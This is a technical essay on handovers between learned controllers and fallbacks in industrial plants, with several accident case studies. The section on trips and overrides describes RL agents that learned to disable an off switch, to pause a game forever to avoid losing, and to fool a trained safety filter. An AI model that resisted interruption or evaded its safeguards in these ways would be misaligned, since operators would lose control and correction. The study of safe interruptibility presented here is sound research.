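A common remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching the policy off and back on. If the policy can return only at 70 percent, the level then takes 7 minutes to climb to 84 and up to 3 more to stop near 90. A fallback that lowers it by 2 points a minute needs another 10 minutes to bring it back to 70. Hysteresis lengthens the cycle to about 20 minutes, but the level still approaches the trip point every time. After one or two exits, it is safer to keep the policy off until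 someone has found the cause.

Frequent switching can make a plant unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own. Suppose that under either controller a deviation from the same operating point shrinks over time, but may first grow by a factor of up to $c$:

$$|x(t)|\le c\,e^{-t/\tau}|x(0)|$$

If each controller stays in charge for a time $T_d$, the deviation is certain to be smaller at the next switch when $c\,e^{-T_d/\tau}<1$, which gives

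$$T_d>\tau\ln c$$

For $c=4$ and $\tau=10$ minutes, this minimum dwell time is about 14 minutes. A system that switches every 5 minutes may still be stable, but the formula no longer guarantees it. The minimum dwell time should delay only the return to the policy, never a switch to the fallback.

Ali and colleagues built both ideas into their hotel controller. An operator can move a unit from shadow to active control, or the software can do so after at least five hours if the predicted rate of limit violations is below 40 percent. The software returns the unit to shadow if the measured rate reaches 60 percent. Because one threshold applies to a predicted rate and the other to a measured rate, the gap between them may not prevent repeated switching. These thresholds may be tolerable for room temperatures but would be far too loose for a reactor.

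Some equipment must stay on or off for a minimum time before it switches again. In the DeepMind and Trane trials, chillers were not supposed to turn on and off more than once every two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team left the number of running chillers to fixed rules. The timer that enforces such a limit should run beneath both the learned and fallback controllers. If each controller keeps its own timer, a handover can reset the count, and the controller taking over can stop a machine that started ten minutes earlier.

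### When operators take over

An operator often needs longer than a PID controller to take over. If the operator needs 10 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the level from rising, the tank's switching limit drops from 84 to 70 percent. An alarm timed for an automatic fallback could therefore come too late for an operator.

Practice affects that time. Before the butadiene column at Yokkaichi had a learned controller, its operators made roughly 35,000 rounds of valve adjustments a year. An operator who joined after the controller entered routine service may have done very few. There is no evidence that this has caused a problem at Yokkaichi, but manual control at similar plants may not stay as good as it was.

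Emergency shutdowns were unusual, so the Mitsui operator drew on his experience of cooling ordinary batches. The committee listed among the accident's underlying causes that skills had not been sufficiently passed down. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand are likely to have to do so when something else has already gone wrong. WorkSafe WA says manual operation is inherently riskier and suggests having a second person check valve positions and plant settings.

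Plants can schedule regular periods of manual or fallback control when conditions are calm and experienced staff are present. This gives operators practice and tests the handover equipment. Operators can practise rarer emergencies on the simulator used to train the policy, if it includes the plant's real modes, alarms and interlocks.

### Exit and return in live cooling and heating trials

Building and data-centre projects provide some of the best published accounts of live handovers, though the evidence is still limited. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments, and notes that performance in the field has degraded as conditions changed.

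*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators to a learned controller that applied them directly, and reports average energy savings of about 30 percent. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could exit AI control at any time and return to the existing rules. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The announcement does not report how often these transfers happened or how well they worked.

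(*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it. In either case, the controller relied on trained neural networks.)

The later trials with Trane used a university cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the building accepted the learned controller's setpoints. The rule-based controller took over again automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off. Afterwards, Trane had to re-enable it by hand, which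 prevented rapid switching between the controllers.

Unlike Simplex, the tolerance-based exit acts only after a limit has been broken. This is reasonable if the result is slightly warm water, but it would not keep the tank below its trip point.

In the trials, the controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. These sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Some limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too, so returning control to it would not necessarily have ended the violation. The engineers also found stuck sensors, missing data and readings in different units from the constraints, in some cases only after the building had rejected the learned controller. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax or correct the constraints.

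The learned controller used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months, which also gave both companies regular practice at handovers. To keep one controller's effects out of the other's results, they dropped the data from the first two hours after each handover, about 8 percent of each day, so the savings exclude any energy lost during the transitions.

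*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of a learned controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller managed heating by sending setpoints to a thermostat over the internet, while the manufacturer's own controls ran the heat pump. Failures of outside software services or measurement systems interrupted the trial five times and took the controller out of service for about seven days in total. Each failure took a student between half a day and two days of work to resolve.

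The controller kept learning during the trial, so a lost command could also corrupt its training data if the software recorded the command as executed. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a command for learning. An operator could use the same check to see whether a handover had taken effect.

A fixed rule prevented setpoints below 17 °C, but the occupants still reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold before adjusting. The other two times, the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, which matched the occupants' stated preference at the time. A fallback triggered by temperature limits would not have activated in those two cases, so the occupants still needed a way to take control themselves.

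## Operating limits, interlocks and trips under an optimising controller

Interlocks and the safety instrumented system must act when neither the controller nor its fallback has kept the plant within limits. Engineers design them assuming they will seldom be needed. An optimising controller can make that assumption false by running the plant closer to its trip points, even if it never sends a forbidden command.

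### Why an optimiser moves towards limits

Suppose a distillation column trips when its base gets too hot, and each degree closer to the trip recovers extra product worth $20,000 a year. If the reward counts only this product, the best temperature is the highest one permitted. With several variables, if profit and limits are all linear, some corner of the permitted region is always optimal, and at least as many limits are active there as there are variables to adjust. The best point can be well inside the limits if profit peaks there, but profit often keeps rising with throughput and energy savings until the plant reaches a limit.

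Temperatures fluctuate, so operators leave a margin between the average temperature and the trip. If the variation is Gaussian and the average is $k$ standard deviations below the trip, the chance that a sampled temperature is above the trip is 0.0032 percent for $k=4$ and 0.135 percent, about 43 times as high, for $k=3$.

Protection has to act once per crossing, however long the crossing lasts. For a smoothly varying Gaussian signal, the number of upward crossings per year is

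$$\nu=\nu_0\,e^{-k^2/2}$$

where $\nu_0$ is how often the signal rises through its own average. If that happens once an hour, the column reaches its trip about 3 times a year at four standard deviations and 97 times at three. The number of crossings rises 33-fold, and the rest of the 43-fold increase comes from longer excursions.

A learned controller may also reduce temperature variation, which lets the company operate closer to the limit at the same calculated risk. Suppose the standard deviation falls from 2 °C to 1 °C, and the company raises the average temperature from 8 °C below the trip to 4 °C below. Both margins are four standard deviations. But if a pump failure heats the column by 5 °C whatever the controller does, a column at its average temperature would previously have stayed 3 °C below the trip and will now exceed it by 1 °C.

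The reward can include the cost of a trip, and the optimiser then keeps some distance. Let each degree be worth $g$ dollars a year, each trip cost $C$ dollars and the standard deviation be $\sigma$. The most profitable margin satisfies

$$k\,e^{-k^2/2}=\frac{g\sigma}{C\nu_0}$$

With $\sigma$ at 1 °C and a trip costing 200,000 dollars, the best margin below the trip temperature is 5.1 standard deviations, and the column trips about once in 50 years. If the reward counts only a few minutes of lost production as the cost of a trip, at 2,000 dollars, the best margin shrinks to 4.0 standard deviations. The column then runs only about 1 °C hotter but trips about 2.5 times a year.

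### What frequent demands do to protection

The demand rate $D$ is how often per year the plant reaches a state in which protection has to act. When demands are rare, engineers estimate the hazard rate, meaning how often per year a demand finds the protection broken, as

$$h=D\times P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the protection fails on demand. If it fails on 1 percent of demands and a demand comes once in ten years, $h$ is 0.001 a year. At two demands a year, the same formula gives 0.02 a year, or one accident in 50 years instead of one in 1,000. Nobody has touched the protection, and its failure probability is still 1 percent.

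Two demands a year is also outside the range for which engineers use this formula. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, limits low-demand operation to one demand a year. The formula overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. If the protection develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test it annually, each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the protection is unavailable 1 percent of the time. At ten demands a year, the formula therefore predicts 0.1 accidents a year. The actual rate can't exceed 0.02, because each fault can cause only one accident before someone discovers it.

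A calculation that allows for this gives a hazard rate of about 0.011 a year at two demands a year, which is still roughly a 12-fold rise. The annual test is also much less useful, because a demand will often reveal a fault before the test does. Above the low-demand range, engineers therefore judge protection mainly by how often it fails. Neither calculation includes the wear that repeated trips cause in valves and other equipment.

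Protection systems can also cause harm when they work. *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes an accident at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, in May 2018. High pressure during a start-up opened a reactor's emergency relief system, whose piping pointed horizontally at an area where contractors were working. More than a tonne of ethylene escaped in under three minutes, welding probably ignited it, and 23 workers were injured. The plant had no learned controller, but a policy that routinely used the relief system to end pressure excursions would repeat that kind of exposure each time.

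### Limits that no logic enforces

Experienced operators also respect limits that no interlock enforces. A pump may run anywhere between 30 and 50 Hz but shake badly between 41 and 44 Hz, so operators, who may have learned this from a colleague, take it quickly through that range and never leave it there. A policy trained on a simulator that doesn't model vibration won't have learned to avoid 42 Hz, and the DCS will accept a command to run there.

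Plant records may show a gap at those speeds without showing the reason for it. Operators might not have run the pump at 42 Hz because it shakes at that speed, or because no product needed that flow, so engineers have to ask which. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the butadiene policy's recommendations for six months, which gave them a chance to object to moves that broke a limit of this kind.

A forbidden range in the middle of a permitted one is awkward to enforce. If a pump must not run between 41 and 44 Hz, a safety filter that picks the nearest permitted speed changes a request for 42.4 Hz to 41 Hz and a request for 42.6 Hz to 44 Hz. When the policy's requests fluctuate around 42.5 Hz, the filter repeatedly drives the pump through the forbidden range. Forbidding every crossing would keep the pump on one side. It is more useful to limit how often the pump crosses and how long each crossing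 takes, which requires a controller that keeps track of crossings.

### The Sayano-Shushenskaya accident of 17 August 2009

On 17 August 2009, the turbine cover of Unit 2 broke loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia, which had ten 640 MW turbines. Water flooded the turbine hall and 75 people died. The unit had been following changes in electricity demand under conventional automatic control.

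Rostekhnadzor, the Russian industrial safety regulator, published its investigation report that October and later removed it from its website, so much of the detail comes from people who worked with the findings. Fedorov and Petrenya (2021), who served on the official commissions, summarise the findings in a scientific journal. Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* uses the plant's logs. Kolesnikov's *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (2009) is a set of slides presenting the official report to insurance engineers. It is the weakest of the three sources but has the most numbers.

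At the water level that day, each turbine had four operating ranges.

| Output | Status |
|---|---|
| 0–265 MW | Allowed |
| 265–570 MW | Not recommended, because of strong pressure pulses and vibration |
| 570–640 MW | Recommended |
| Above 640 MW | Forbidden |

A turbine had to cross the non-recommended range to get from low to high output. The limits also depended on the water level. According to Kolesnikov, the water stood 212 metres above the turbines instead of the design value of 197, which lengthened each stay in that range.

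On the night of 16–17 August, a fire at another station, Bratsk, cut its link to the regional dispatch centre, and the dispatcher gave Sayano-Shushenskaya the job of balancing the grid. Unit 2 had started at 23:14 as the priority unit for this work. Staff considered it the most reliable because of its recent maintenance. An automatic system shared the required power among the units and took Unit 2 through the not-recommended range five times. The cover failed on the sixth pass, at 08:13, when the unit was at about 475 MW.

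Earlier crossings were many but short. Fedorov and Petrenya report 210 crossings under the automatic system, apparently for Unit 2. Kolesnikov reports 232 for that unit in 2009, lasting 46 minutes in total, or about 12 seconds each. The two counts may cover different periods.

Power Magazine reports that the turbine's vibration increased fourfold from April and reached 840 micrometres at the time of the failure, when the maximum acceptable value was 160. The turbine had no automatic trip for high vibration, so it kept running. According to the magazine, a new monitoring system was running, but operators were not allowed to rely on its data because the plant had not formally accepted it. Kolesnikov, however, lists the same system as out of service.

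The control system was acting on a machine that was already damaged. Investigators examined 49 of the 80 steel studs that held the cover down. By Kolesnikov's count, 41 had fatigue cracks, 6 had no nuts and only 2 had failed without prior cracking. The fatigue damage covered about 65 percent of the cross-section on average, so it must have built up well before the last night. After the repair earlier that year, vibration was already at 93 percent of the limit, while Kolesnikov says it should have been at 38 percent.

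Unit 4 entered the same range 490 times in 2009, for 98 minutes in total, and its cover held, so the crossings alone do not explain the failure. In the failed turbine, which vibrated far more than the others, they added load cycles to studs that were already cracking. Kolesnikov faults the automatic system for dividing the load without accounting for each unit's condition and vibration. A better division might have delayed the failure, but the studs would still have been cracked.

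The official response focused mainly on maintenance and management. The head of Rostekhnadzor blamed poor maintenance for the excessive vibration and said the turbine failed when it had to make up for lost output at Bratsk, according to Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity*. Russia's Investigative Committee reported that a court later convicted the plant's director, its chief engineer, two of his deputies and three employees of the equipment monitoring service of violating safety rules.

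One engineer proposes a different immediate cause in an article published by IAHR (2020), a water engineering association. In this account, the turbine's speed controller closed the water gates too fast during a shutdown, and the water below the turbine pulled apart, then slammed back up against the cover. That would be a more direct control fault. However, Power Magazine describes Unit 2's gates as open when the cover came off, and the fatigue cracks are strong physical evidence that the studs had been failing for some time.

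A learned controller rewarded for following demand could have made the same crossings. Penalising time spent in the range might not have changed much, because 46 minutes is a tiny part of a year. The reward would have to penalise each crossing, and more heavily for a turbine in poor condition, so the policy would need vibration among its inputs. The rebuilt station does not rely on the load controller for this. Fedorov and Petrenya report that vibration monitoring is now part of the plant's protection, with three redundant channels.

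### The Foundation Food Group nitrogen release

Sayano-Shushenskaya lacked a working vibration trip. A freezer at the Foundation Food Group poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, had an interlock against overfilling, but the interlock depended on the same sensor as the freezer's conventional level controller. On 28 January 2021 liquid nitrogen overflowed from the freezer, its vapour displaced the oxygen in the room, and six people died. Two had been working on the freezer, and the other four went in to investigate or help.

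The freezer at Foundation Food Group dipped cooked chicken into a bath of liquid nitrogen. It measured the bath's depth with a bubbler tube, which releases gas below the surface and registers the pressure needed to push it out. CSB's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023) explains that the tube had bent upwards, probably during maintenance that morning, until its tip was above the level at which the bath overflowed. The measured depth was then zero however full the bath was, so the controller called for more nitrogen. The interlock that should have shut off the supply at a high level relied on the same tube, so it did not act.

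CSB investigators reproduced the failure with water. The bath overflowed while the controller measured no liquid and kept the inlet at maximum flow. When they fitted a straight tube, both the controller and the interlock worked. The freezer's log for the day of the accident contained no high-level event.

Linde, which originally designed the freezer, had considered a bubbler failure in its hazard analysis. The team listed the high-level alarm as one of the safeguards, but the alarm also relied on the bubbler. In the CSB's words, Linde "incorrectly identified the bubbler tube as a safeguard for itself". The team had grouped several causes of overflow together, and the interlock looked like a safeguard for the whole group because it would have worked against a control valve stuck open.

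The hazard formula understates the risk when the controller and the interlock share a level sensor. Suppose such sensors fail low once in 20 years and the interlock fails on 1 percent of demands. If the two failures are independent, the formula gives one overflow in 2,000 years. With a shared sensor, every low failure both causes the demand and disables the interlock, so the bath overflows once in 20 years. The turbine in Florida in January 2019 had a similar weakness because its three power readings all drew on one transformer.

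Messer, which had taken over the design and leased the freezer to the plant, later fitted two independent tubes of stiffer pipe and a temperature sensor at the inlet to detect escaping liquid. The sensor is especially useful because it doesn't rely on a bubbler. A missing clamp had made the original tube easier to bend, but better fastening alone would not have been enough, because Messer's survey of 14 other freezers found two more damaged tubes that had both their clamps.

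A policy that read only the bubbler would have kept filling the bath too. With more inputs, it might have detected the false reading, because a bath cannot stay empty at maximum inflow. That would improve the control, but the plant would still need separate protection, since the policy could be wrong for other reasons. Engineers should also hesitate to give a policy the safety system's own sensor as an input. If that sensor fails, it may both give the policy a false reading and disable the trip.

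### Trips and overrides as training signals

Depending on how developers record it, a trip during training can teach a policy to avoid trips, ignore them or cause them. Many simulators end the episode at a trip, after which the policy earns nothing more. If every step costs 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, running forever costs

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99}=100\ \text{points}$$

Suppose a trip deducts 20 points and ends the episode. If every step of normal running also loses points, and a full episode would lose more than 20, the best policy trips the plant immediately. If each step earned 1 point instead, a trip would lose up to 100 points of future reward as well as the 20, and the best policy would avoid it. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy when episodes never end, but when a trip can end them, it can change whether the policy seeks or avoids a trip.

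*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter with a reward that has separate terms for breaking a limit, changing the requested command, surviving and ending an episode early. This makes the trade-off between them visible, but designers still have to choose the right size for each term. Too strong an incentive to avoid an ending can also cause problems. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong recall a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

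A controller can also learn to use a trip as a reset. Suppose a column has drifted into a state that loses 40 points an hour and takes 10 hours to correct, for a total of 400. If the simulator deducts 50 points for a trip and then restarts the column in perfect condition, tripping scores better. On the real column, a restart might take a day and lose 2,400 points. This risk follows from the arithmetic, not from any of the accidents above. Developers can remove it by simulating the shutdown and restart at their full length and counting all the lost points.

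Human interventions can also change what a controller learns. In Orseau and Armstrong's main example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is then only about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would still rather have the boxes brought in. A policy could similarly learn to avoid a profitable operating point because nervous operators often take over there.

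Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if it still ends up with the policy that would be best without further interruptions. They compared two standard methods that estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

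Q-learning values the next state $s'$ by the best action available there, even if an operator then does something else. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if an operator chose it, so frequent interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy.

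The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the controller keeps trying every action in each one. Interruptions must therefore leave the policy some chance to act, even if that chance shrinks over time. A trip that always acts at the same limit leaves no such chance, so the result applies better to occasional operator takeovers than to fixed protection. It also does not cover the large neural networks that industrial policies usually rely on.

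Orseau and Armstrong left open how interruptions affect methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that such methods adapt to interruptions. In a small simulated world with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa and a direct search method learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left it alone. In another task, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it, and the other two methods avoided it.

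It helps for a learned controller to ignore changes to its actions when an operator takes over, but it is harmful when the change comes from damage or a trip. Langlois and Everitt suggest that developers can choose whether the controller ignores a change by choosing which action to record. If developers record the action that the equipment executed, Q-learning ignores the change. If they record the action that the policy chose and treat the change as part of the plant's response, the policy learns to account for it. This method works only when the change depends on the policy's choice in the present state.

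The textbook-length survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action. This works when an operator takes over, but after a trip it can hide which command led to the shutdown. Plant logs therefore need to record the commanded action, the executed action and the reason for each override.

Penalising a policy for overrides teaches it to avoid them, but it may learn to fool the safeguard instead of acting safely. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a system by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocked dangerous actions and the agent lost reward for each one. Over time the agent learned to avoid those actions. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent in the same work also learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter. A fixed interlock with its own sensor is harder to fool than a filter of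 this kind.

Good performance is also weak evidence that a policy has learned to respect a limit. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a simple game earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Without a filter, the agent settled at a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

### Countermeasures and their costs

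Engineers can set the operating margin from an agreed number of demands a year. Turning the crossing formula round gives

$$k=\sqrt{2\ln(\nu_0/D)}$$

For the column, limiting demands to one in ten years requires a margin of 4.8 standard deviations, while allowing two a year requires 4.1. The difference is about 0.7 °C, which costs roughly 13,500 dollars a year in lost product, a small amount compared with the cost of twenty times as many trips. A year of data provides little evidence about events this rare, and the formula leaves out demands caused by equipment faults. Engineers should therefore treat the result as a minimum margin and check it against known upsets such as the pump failure.

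The plant should also count demands on the protection system after it switches the policy on. If the old rate was one in ten years, the probability of two in the first year by chance would be about 0.5 percent. Two demands that soon would be a good reason to switch the policy off and investigate, even if the protection worked both times. Alarm limits well below the trip give earlier warning because the plant reaches them more often.

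Testing the protection more often can compensate for extra demands only up to a point. To bring the hazard rate back to 0.001 a year at two demands a year, technicians would have to test about every 18 days instead of annually. Each test takes time, and some tests involve bypassing the protection or stopping the plant.

Training with the protection active can reduce the number of demands on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* warns that a policy trained without a filter may keep triggering it and oscillate at the boundary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that robot policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy and a filter together, performance fell and safety became slightly worse when the policy did not train through the filter. Cutting the maximum safety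 penalty to a quarter of its original value also made the system less safe, while doubling it left safety unchanged and slightly reduced performance.

A policy protected by a filter may become too cautious, because it never encounters the states beyond the filter. In a plant, the filter's limit should be some way inside the trip limit. Otherwise the policy can learn to operate right at the filter's limit, where only the trip protects against small errors.

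Every sensor, logic unit or valve that engineers add to make protection independent can also fail by tripping a healthy plant. If either of two sensors can stop the process and each averages one false trip every 20 years, the plant will average one every 10 years. Tripping only when two of three sensors agree reduces false trips but needs a third sensor.

Where damage accumulates, operators can limit each machine's crossings per year and add a trip on the damage signal itself. Six turbines like those at Sayano-Shushenskaya, all kept between 570 and 640 MW, could together follow a 420 MW change in demand without any crossings. For a larger change, the controller could move one turbine across and use the others for the smaller swings. The station would lose some flexibility, and grid operators would sometimes have to get the missing power elsewhere.

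## Correct local actions that together make a plant unsafe

A plant can become unsafe while every controller meets its target and every trip works as designed. Controllers share steam, cooling water, pumps and grid voltage, so one can meet its target by using up a margin that another needs. Engineers call such links between control loops coupling.

### Two temperatures on one column

Suppose the distillation column has two temperature loops. One cools the top by raising the reflux, which is condensed product that flows back into the column. The other warms the bottom by raising the steam. Each input affects both temperatures. If $r$ and $s$ are the changes in reflux and steam, in points of valve travel, the temperatures eventually change by

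$$\Delta T_{\text{top}}=-1.0\,r+0.8\,s\qquad \Delta T_{\text{bottom}}=-0.6\,r+0.8\,s$$

An operator wants the top of the column to be 2 °C cooler. With the steam loop in manual, 2 more points of reflux are enough. In automatic, the loop adds steam because the extra reflux cools the bottom, and that steam warms the top again. The column settles after a total of 5 more points of reflux and 3.75 more points of steam. Both temperatures are then on target, but the steam valve has 3.75 points less travel left. If the valve had started with only 1 point left, the top loop would still reach its target, but the bottom would end up 0.9 °C too cold, and no steam would be left to handle a cold feed.

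The relative gain array, which the control engineer Edgar Bristol proposed in 1966, measures this interaction. It divides the effect of an input when the other loops are in manual by its effect when they hold their own targets perfectly. For two inputs and two outputs, the main entry is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{K_{12}K_{21}}{K_{11}K_{22}}}=\frac{1}{1-0.6}=2.5$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the long-run effect of input $j$ on output $i$. A value of 1 means that the other loop makes no difference. Here, reflux has 2.5 times as much effect on the top temperature when the steam loop is in manual, and also when the steam valve is stuck at a limit. A policy trained with the steam loop in automatic would suddenly face a process 2.5 times as responsive. In the earlier oscillation example with lags of 2 minutes and 1 minute, that change alone would bring the outer controller with $k=0.6$ exactly to its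 stability limit of 1.5.

If engineers paired the loops the other way, with steam controlling the top, the entry would be $1-2.5=-1.5$. The negative sign means that closing the reflux loop reverses the effect of steam on the top temperature. One point of steam warms the top by 0.8 °C when the reflux loop is in manual, but cools it by 0.53 °C when the reflux loop is holding the bottom temperature. A policy that learned in one mode would move the steam in the wrong direction in the other.

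The array includes only long-run effects, so it doesn't show how quickly each loop responds. It also contains no information about spare capacity and doesn't detect one-way coupling. If an upstream unit disturbs a downstream one but not the reverse, $K_{12}K_{21}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1, however large the disturbance.

### The Longford explosion of 25 September 1998

At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, three automatic actions stopped the flow of warm oil to a heat exchanger while cold liquid kept arriving. The exchanger later broke, and the explosion and fire killed two people and injured eight. The plant had no learned controller, and its original 1969 pneumatic instruments still controlled most of the unit. Bob Weiss, a technical expert for the Royal Commission that investigated the accident, gives a minute-by-minute account in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Lessons from Longford*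 (2018).

The unit washed natural gas with a light oil, called lean oil, which absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons. Distillation columns then removed the hydrocarbons from the oil so that the plant could reuse it. On its way back, the hot lean oil heated the bottom of one column through heat exchanger GP905. That part of the column normally ran at about 100 °C.

The night before the accident was cold, and a faulty temperature valve on one of the gas absorbers added to an unusually heavy build-up of cold liquid. At 05:51 the absorber's level display went off the top of its scale and stayed there for five and a half hours. The liquid very probably overflowed into the oil circuit and flooded the column. Light material then seems to have carried over into the lean oil and raised the level in a tank downstream.

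| Time | Automatic action | Local purpose | Effect on the oil circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 07:03 | A level controller closed the tank's inlet valve | Keep the tank from overfilling | Cut the flow through the pumps feeding the tank |
| 08:19 | A low-flow trip stopped those pumps | Protect them from damage | Cut off the tank's supply |
| 08:30 | A low-level trip stopped the pumps downstream of the tank | Protect them from damage | Stopped the circulation of warm oil |

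No controller was set up to keep the exchanger warm. Gas and cold liquid kept flowing in, and a later simulation estimated that GP905 had reached −48 °C by 09:30, cold enough to make its carbon steel brittle. The operators regarded the loss of lean oil as a production problem. They spent the morning dealing with a leaking exchanger, trying repeatedly to restart the pumps, and responding to a stream of alarms from a different unit. The low-flow trip may have hindered the restart, because an operator had to hold the start button down until flow was established, and nobody on shift knew this. The Commission did not determine why the pumps would not start.

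The pumps appeared to restart at about 12:17. At 12:25, as hot oil entered the cold exchanger, the exchanger fractured and released 20 to 25 tonnes of hydrocarbons.

The automatic actions explain why the exchanger got cold, but people then had almost four hours to prevent the fracture. The Commission identified training and procedures as the underlying cause. According to Weiss, isolating the rich oil (the oil carrying the absorbed hydrocarbons) from the absorbers would have prevented the accident. An earlier version of the operating instructions required this but gave no reason, and the requirement disappeared when Esso standardised its procedures.

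A policy controlling the tank level would probably have closed the same valve. It could have accounted for the harm only if its inputs and reward had included the oil circulation and the exchanger's temperature. A fixed interlock that isolates the cold side whenever the warm oil stops would be simpler and easier to check.

### The Tosoh explosion of 13 November 2011

An explosion that killed one employee at Tosoh's vinyl chloride plant in Nanyo, Japan, also began with a correct automatic shutdown, but operators took most of the later steps. No learned controller was involved. In its 2012 report, Tosoh's investigation committee (five outside specialists and five company managers) reconstructed the sequence from the DCS records.

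The plant cracked a chlorinated liquid into vinyl chloride and hydrogen chloride. A distillation column separated the two, and the hydrogen chloride went back to two reactor lines that made more of the liquid. At 03:39 a valve on line A failed open, and 13 minutes later an interlock stopped the line. Operators shut down two of the three cracking furnaces to match, which cut the load from 100 to 45 percent.

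When the feed to the column dropped sharply, the temperature at tray 18 fell from 80 to 57 °C. Operators added steam and reduced the reflux until tray 18 was back at 80 °C, then judged the column stable and turned to other equipment. Both changes warm the whole column, and the temperature at the top rose from −24 to 38 °C. The vapour leaving the top, normally pure hydrogen chloride, was about 60 percent vinyl chloride by weight.

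This mixture fed line B for about an hour and a half, until rising oxygen levels there forced staff to shut down the whole plant. They followed the normal shutdown procedure and sealed the mixture in a drum. Rust in the drum had formed a catalyst, so the two substances slowly reacted and gave off heat. The drum burst at 15:24, more than nine hours after the shutdown.

The committee's report describes two alarms for the column's top temperature, although *Tosoh Accident in Japan*, Meyer's short English summary, states that there were none. One alarm got lost among the many other DCS alarms. The other was a wall lamp, classed as minor, that operators could not easily see from their seats. Another alarm of the same kind would therefore have helped little. Tosoh's plan included an interlock that responds to several thermometers near the top. It stops the furnaces, the reactors and the column's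 steam but keeps the reflux running.

In ordinary operation, 80 °C was a useful target for tray 18 because it limited how much hydrogen chloride left the column at the bottom. At 45 percent load, a reading of 80 °C no longer meant that the top was cold. A policy trained near full load and rewarded for the tray 18 temperature could make the same mistake as the operators while its score improved.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

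Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage made generators disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors. The full report it accompanied, by a 49-member panel that ENTSO-E convened, lists no learned controller among the root causes.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in MVAr and active power, the part that does useful work, in MW.

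Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two oscillations before the collapse. A converter caused the first, a forced oscillation at 0.63 Hz that began at 12:03. The second, a 0.2 Hz swing between regions of the European grid, began at 12:19. Operators cut exports and connected more transmission lines, including 11 in Spain. These measures increased the damping. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6 percent for the faster oscillation and about 4 percent for the slower one.

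The same measures raised the voltage. An energised line acts partly like a capacitor, producing reactive power that depends on its voltage, but it also absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. If a line produces and absorbs 100 MVAr, a 30 percent drop in current reduces the absorption to 49 MVAr and leaves a surplus of 51. Connecting another line adds production and spreads the current across more lines, which reduces absorption further.

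The benefit of extra lines depends on how heavily the grid is loaded. In a four-generator test system, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues doubled the number of lines between two regions. Damping rose from 2.4 to 6.2 percent when the lines carried a lot of power, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 percent when they carried little. A lightly loaded line still produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, so operators would be accepting that rise for very little extra damping.

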